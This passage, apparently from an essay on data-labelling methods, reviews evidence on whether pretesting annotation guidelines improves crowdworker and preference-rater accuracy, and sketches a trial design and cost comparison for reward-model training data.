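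The researchers gave some of the six tasks an unusual intended reading. In one, wolves and foxes counted as dogs. In another, a "fake dog" meant an animal that people confuse with a dog.

| What the instructions included | Average accuracy, six tasks | Wolves count as dogs | "Fake dog" means a similar animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 72.4% | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
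| Images of hard cases | 85.8% | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| Short descriptions of hard cases | 89.3% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Images and descriptions | 88.6% | 87.0% | 81.8% |

Random examples raised accuracy on average but slightly lowered it when wolves counted as dogs. Descriptions of hard cases worked better than images in all six tasks, perhaps because a description covers a whole category. This suggests pairing each example in a preference guideline, such as one about a child's weight, with the general rule it illustrates.

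Workers also applied the decisions to cases that the instructions didn't mention. When the instructions ruled out robot dogs without mentioning stuffed toys, accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to between 89% and 100%. Accuracy on wolves and foxes never exceeded 74%, because workers had to recognise the animals as well as know the rule.

The experiment also produced confident mistakes like those in the arithmetic of mixed readings. With random examples, most of the nine workers mislabelled ambiguous images in the two tasks shown in the table, so a majority vote would have hidden the problem.

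These results are good evidence that settling hard cases before labelling improves accuracy on similar cases, but weaker evidence that workers need to find those cases. Pradhan and colleagues didn't include a version in which the instructions' writers chose the hard cases without workers' help, and they built the test images partly from cases that workers had found. The researchers judged four of 15 cases useful when workers submitted them independently, and five of 15 when workers could see earlier submissions. But some cases surprised the researchers, who hadn't known that "toy dog" is also a term for small breeds such as chihuahuas.

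*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) compared instructions improved with workers' feedback to instructions improved without it, a comparison that Pradhan and colleagues left out. Eleven students, most of whom had posted crowdsourcing tasks before, spent 18 minutes improving one set of instructions with the feedback and 18 minutes improving another by sorting through the data themselves. Two experts who did not know how each set had been produced then scored the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguous item they covered.

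For a task about pictures of cars, both experts gave higher scores to the instructions written with feedback (4.0 against 2.8, and 3.2 against 2.0). The study was small, though, and these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11 for each expert). For a task about travel websites, neither expert's scores differed. Bragg and colleagues couldn't measure label accuracy, because each student had a different idea of what should count as a car or a travel site. Their results don't show whether feedback from workers works better than a careful look through the data.

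Sometimes several workers called an item unambiguous but gave conflicting answers to it. Asking workers only which items are confusing would miss these cases.

Workers often complete a task even when they notice that it is unclear. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, surveyed 100 workers, and just over half said that more than 30% of the tasks they had worked on were unclear. About 27% said they complete more than half of the unclear tasks they come across. Most believed that clarity affected their performance, but the survey didn't check their work.

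### Guidelines revised between rounds

Many labelling projects revise their guidelines after a trial round and report that agreement rose. In *LazyReview* (2025), annotators sorted comments from peer reviews of research papers into types of lazy criticism. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.32 under the original guidelines, 0.36 after the researchers added material from a second set of guidelines, and 0.48 after they added examples. These annotators hadn't helped to write the guidelines, so private discussions among the writers can't explain the rise. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a project on arguments with unstated premises, agreement rose from 0.100 to 0.412 over four rounds, but the researchers also trained the annotators and narrowed the material to controversial content during those rounds.

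In both projects, annotators had more practice by the time they used the later guideline, which could raise agreement even if the wording hadn't changed. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators reviewed their own answers, and on one task their agreement rose from 0.685 to 0.731. But practice doesn't always raise agreement much. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared labels from the beginning and end of a long project on persuasion techniques and found that agreement had barely risen (0.319 to 0.327).

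The rise of 0.16 in *LazyReview* is larger than either of those changes, so the new guidelines probably contributed. The tasks differ too much for a firmer conclusion.

Comparing gains in agreement within one project can help separate the effect of the guidelines' wording from the effect of practice. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators labelled three batches and discussed their disagreements between batches. Agreement rose most on which words to highlight, after a major rewrite of the passage on highlighting. Practice alone would be less likely to help most where the guidelines had changed. However, the annotators had updated the guidelines themselves, so they may have been applying what they agreed in discussion rather than the new wording.

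None of these figures shows whether the annotators came to agree on the reading that the writers intended.

### Evidence from surveys

Survey researchers have pretested questions since the 1930s, but Presser and colleagues (2004) wrote in a review that little was known about how far pretests "serve their intended purpose and lead to improved questionnaires".

It is hard to tell whether pretesting improves labels, partly because different pretests find different problems. In 1994, Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair tested the same questionnaire with several methods, including cognitive interviews and expert panels. The methods differed in how many problems they found and what kinds, and the expert panels found the most. But the experts weren't the people who ran the interviews, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it. A long list of problems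 may also include many that would never affect an answer.

A better test is whether interviews predict the results of real surveys. In 1997, Gordon Willis and Susan Schechter used interviews to predict how changing the wording of several questions would alter people's answers. When they tried the different wordings in real surveys, their predictions mostly held. More recent work by Tourangeau and colleagues also suggests that interviews can predict which questions will cause trouble. This is encouraging for guideline writers, though fixing a problem is harder than predicting it.

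The US Census Bureau used cognitive theory and research to redesign the procedures for a survey about income and government benefits, then checked the answers against outside records. The new procedures encouraged households to consult their own financial records. By the second round of interviews, people reported amounts of income much more accurately, but they made about as many mistakes as before about whether they had received a benefit at all. The redesign went well beyond rewording questions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of pretesting alone. It does show that a well-researched revision can correct one kind of error without reducing another.

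The household survey described earlier is another reason for caution, because many misunderstandings remained after the agencies' pretests. There might have been even more without pretesting.

Pretests can also find problems that don't exist. Conrad and Blair (2009), in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, asked interviewers and independent judges to identify problems in the same interviews. When interviewers probed beyond what a participant had said, they tended to see problems that most of the judges didn't. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* describes an experiment within the pretest of a health survey, in which interviewers asked 41 people directly about particular problems and asked 26 people neutral questions. The researchers conclude that asking directly about a problem can lead people to agree that they had one.

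A false alarm in pretesting wastes discussion time and may also lead the writers to add an unnecessary rule, which lengthens the guideline and can conflict with existing rules. Scripted, neutral probes reduce this risk. *Cognitive Interviews* (2007), a best-practice guide from the University of Michigan, reports that ordinary survey interviewers detected problems effectively with scripted probes, and that when specialists improvise, independent judges often disagree about what participants meant. With a good script, a labelling team could therefore use its own project staff to run the interviews.

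### Language models as test readers

A developer could ask a language model to list the passages in a draft guideline that raters might misunderstand. This takes minutes, so the developer could do it for every draft. It is unclear whether the model finds the same problems as people do. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the problems found by a model and by people in the same guideline.

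Earlier programs scored instructions for clarity. Nouri, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) studied whether a program could identify flaws in task descriptions. In *Supporting Requesters in Writing Clear Crowdsourcing Task Descriptions Through Computational Flaw Assessment*, Nouri, Prakash and colleagues (2023) built a tool that gives writers clarity scores as they draft, and concluded that the tool reliably predicts overall clarity.

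Clarity scores can be less informative than they seem. Gadiraju and colleagues collected clarity ratings for 7,100 tasks and trained a model to predict them. On a five-point scale, its predictions were off by 0.4 points on average. The ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.53, so if they were normally distributed, predicting the mean rating for every task would have been off by about 0.42 points on average. The ratings also recorded only how clear a description seemed, not whether people had understood it correctly.

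A developer can check with little effort how well a current model finds problems in guidelines, by giving it a guideline that has already been tested in interviews. If the interviews found 12 problems and the model lists 40, including nine of those 12, it has found 75% of the known problems. The other 31 may be false alarms or problems that the interviews missed, which is quite possible when ten interviews find only about a third of the problems in a guideline. To sort them, the developer can write a pair of responses for each suspected ambiguity, so that each reading of the guideline favours a different response, and give the pairs to a few raters.

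Even a model that finds every possible reading can't tell the developer how many raters hold each one.

### The trial that would settle it

A direct test would compare raters who work from the original guideline with raters who work from a pretested one. A developer could run it in six steps:

1. **Fix the standard.** The guideline's writers record the intended reading, and people who know it label the boundary pairs in advance. Otherwise the writers might change their minds during the pretest and then score the original against a standard it never had.
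2. **Prepare three guidelines.** One is the original. One team revises it after cognitive interviews, and another team spends the same number of hours revising it without them. The third version shows whether any gain came from the interviews or just from a second look.
3. **Randomise the raters.** Each rater sees one guideline and has never worked with the others. All of them label the same pairs on the same screen.
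4. **Use new pairs.** None should have appeared in the interviews. They should include controls, such as a question about the child's weight after the parent has already given it.
5. **Train a reward model on each set of labels.** The starting model and settings stay the same. Repeating the training with different random seeds and different subsets of raters shows how much the scores vary by chance.
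6. **Run both audits.** Apply the regression to the labels and the matched responses to the reward models.

The main outcome could be how often raters choose a single dose when the weight is missing. Controls are just as important, because they show whether raters have learned to recognise necessary questions or just to prefer questions in general. In the second case, raters under the new guideline would also start to favour questions that the parent has already answered. If the labels improve but the reward model still penalises questions, the cause is probably its training or the model it started from, and revising the guideline further won't fix it.

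### How many raters the trial needs

Suppose 62% of raters choose the single dose under the original guideline, as in the example where 60% misread "helpful", and the developer wants to detect a fall to 50%. The usual formula for the number of independent labels in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With shares of 0.62 and 0.50, n is about 264.

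If each rater labels 20 relevant pairs and the correlation between one rater's labels is 0.1, the earlier formula for repeated labelling multiplies the required number of labels by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs about 767 labels, or 39 raters. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger improvement.

| Share choosing the single dose falls from 62% to | Raters who still misread "helpful" | Independent labels per group | Labels at 20 per rater | Raters per group |
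|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 53% | 1,508 | 4,372 | 219 |
| 50% | 43% | 264 | 767 | 39 |
| 34% | 20% | 46 | 133 | 7 |

The formula is unreliable with as few as seven raters, so a developer who expects a large effect should still recruit more than that.

The assumed correlation of 0.1 may be much too low for these pairs. In the example, raters choose the single dose either 90% or 20% of the time, depending on how they read "helpful". That difference accounts for about half of the variation in the labels (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7² ≈ 0.118, out of 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.236), which makes the correlation about 0.5. With 20 relevant labels per rater, the trial would then need 139 raters per group instead of 39.

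The trial needs far fewer relevant labels overall if each rater provides fewer of them. With five per rater, each group needs 159 raters but only 795 relevant labels, compared with 2,780. If one pair in ten is relevant, each rater labels 50 pairs, and each group produces 7,950 labels for training its reward model. The developer can estimate the correlation with a small pilot before committing to a number.

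Even a large trial would test only one guideline, and its result might not apply to others, because a bad guideline leaves more room for improvement than a good one and some teams are better at interviewing than others. To show that pretesting works in general, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with guidelines from perhaps ten different teams, and account for variation among teams as well as raters when they estimate the uncertainty of the result.

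### Interviews or relabelling

A developer who can't wait for that trial has to decide whether a pretest is worth its price. If staff cost $60 an hour and each participant receives $50 (both invented figures), ten interviews that each take three staff hours would cost $2,300 in total. The same money would buy 4,600 labels at 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use.

Relabelling 40,000 pairs once would cost $20,000, so ten interviews are worth paying for if they have at least a 12% chance of preventing that expense. That chance depends on whether the guideline has a serious fault, whether the interviews find it, and whether the revision works. Suppose a quarter of guidelines contain a passage that 43% of raters misread in the same way. Under the earlier assumptions, ten interviews would find it 91% of the time. If the revision then works 60% of the time, the overall chance is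 0.25 × 0.91 × 0.6, or about 14%, just above the 12% needed. The 60% is an assumption that the missing trial would test.

If the misreading affects one pair in ten and the developer can relabel only those pairs, relabelling costs $2,000, slightly less than the interviews. But the developer first has to discover the misreading and write a clearer guideline. By then, the developer may already have used the faulty labels to train a reward model and a language model. If nobody discovers the misreading, the developer releases a model with the bias.

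The price of interviews hardly matters for large projects. Lambert estimates that getting the most from human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and ten interviews would cost less than 1% of a $300,000 budget. A project with only 2,000 labels, worth $1,000, would do better with written probes or workers' feedback. In Bragg and colleagues' experiment, three workers reviewed each of 300 images at five cents per review, so feedback on the whole set cost $45.
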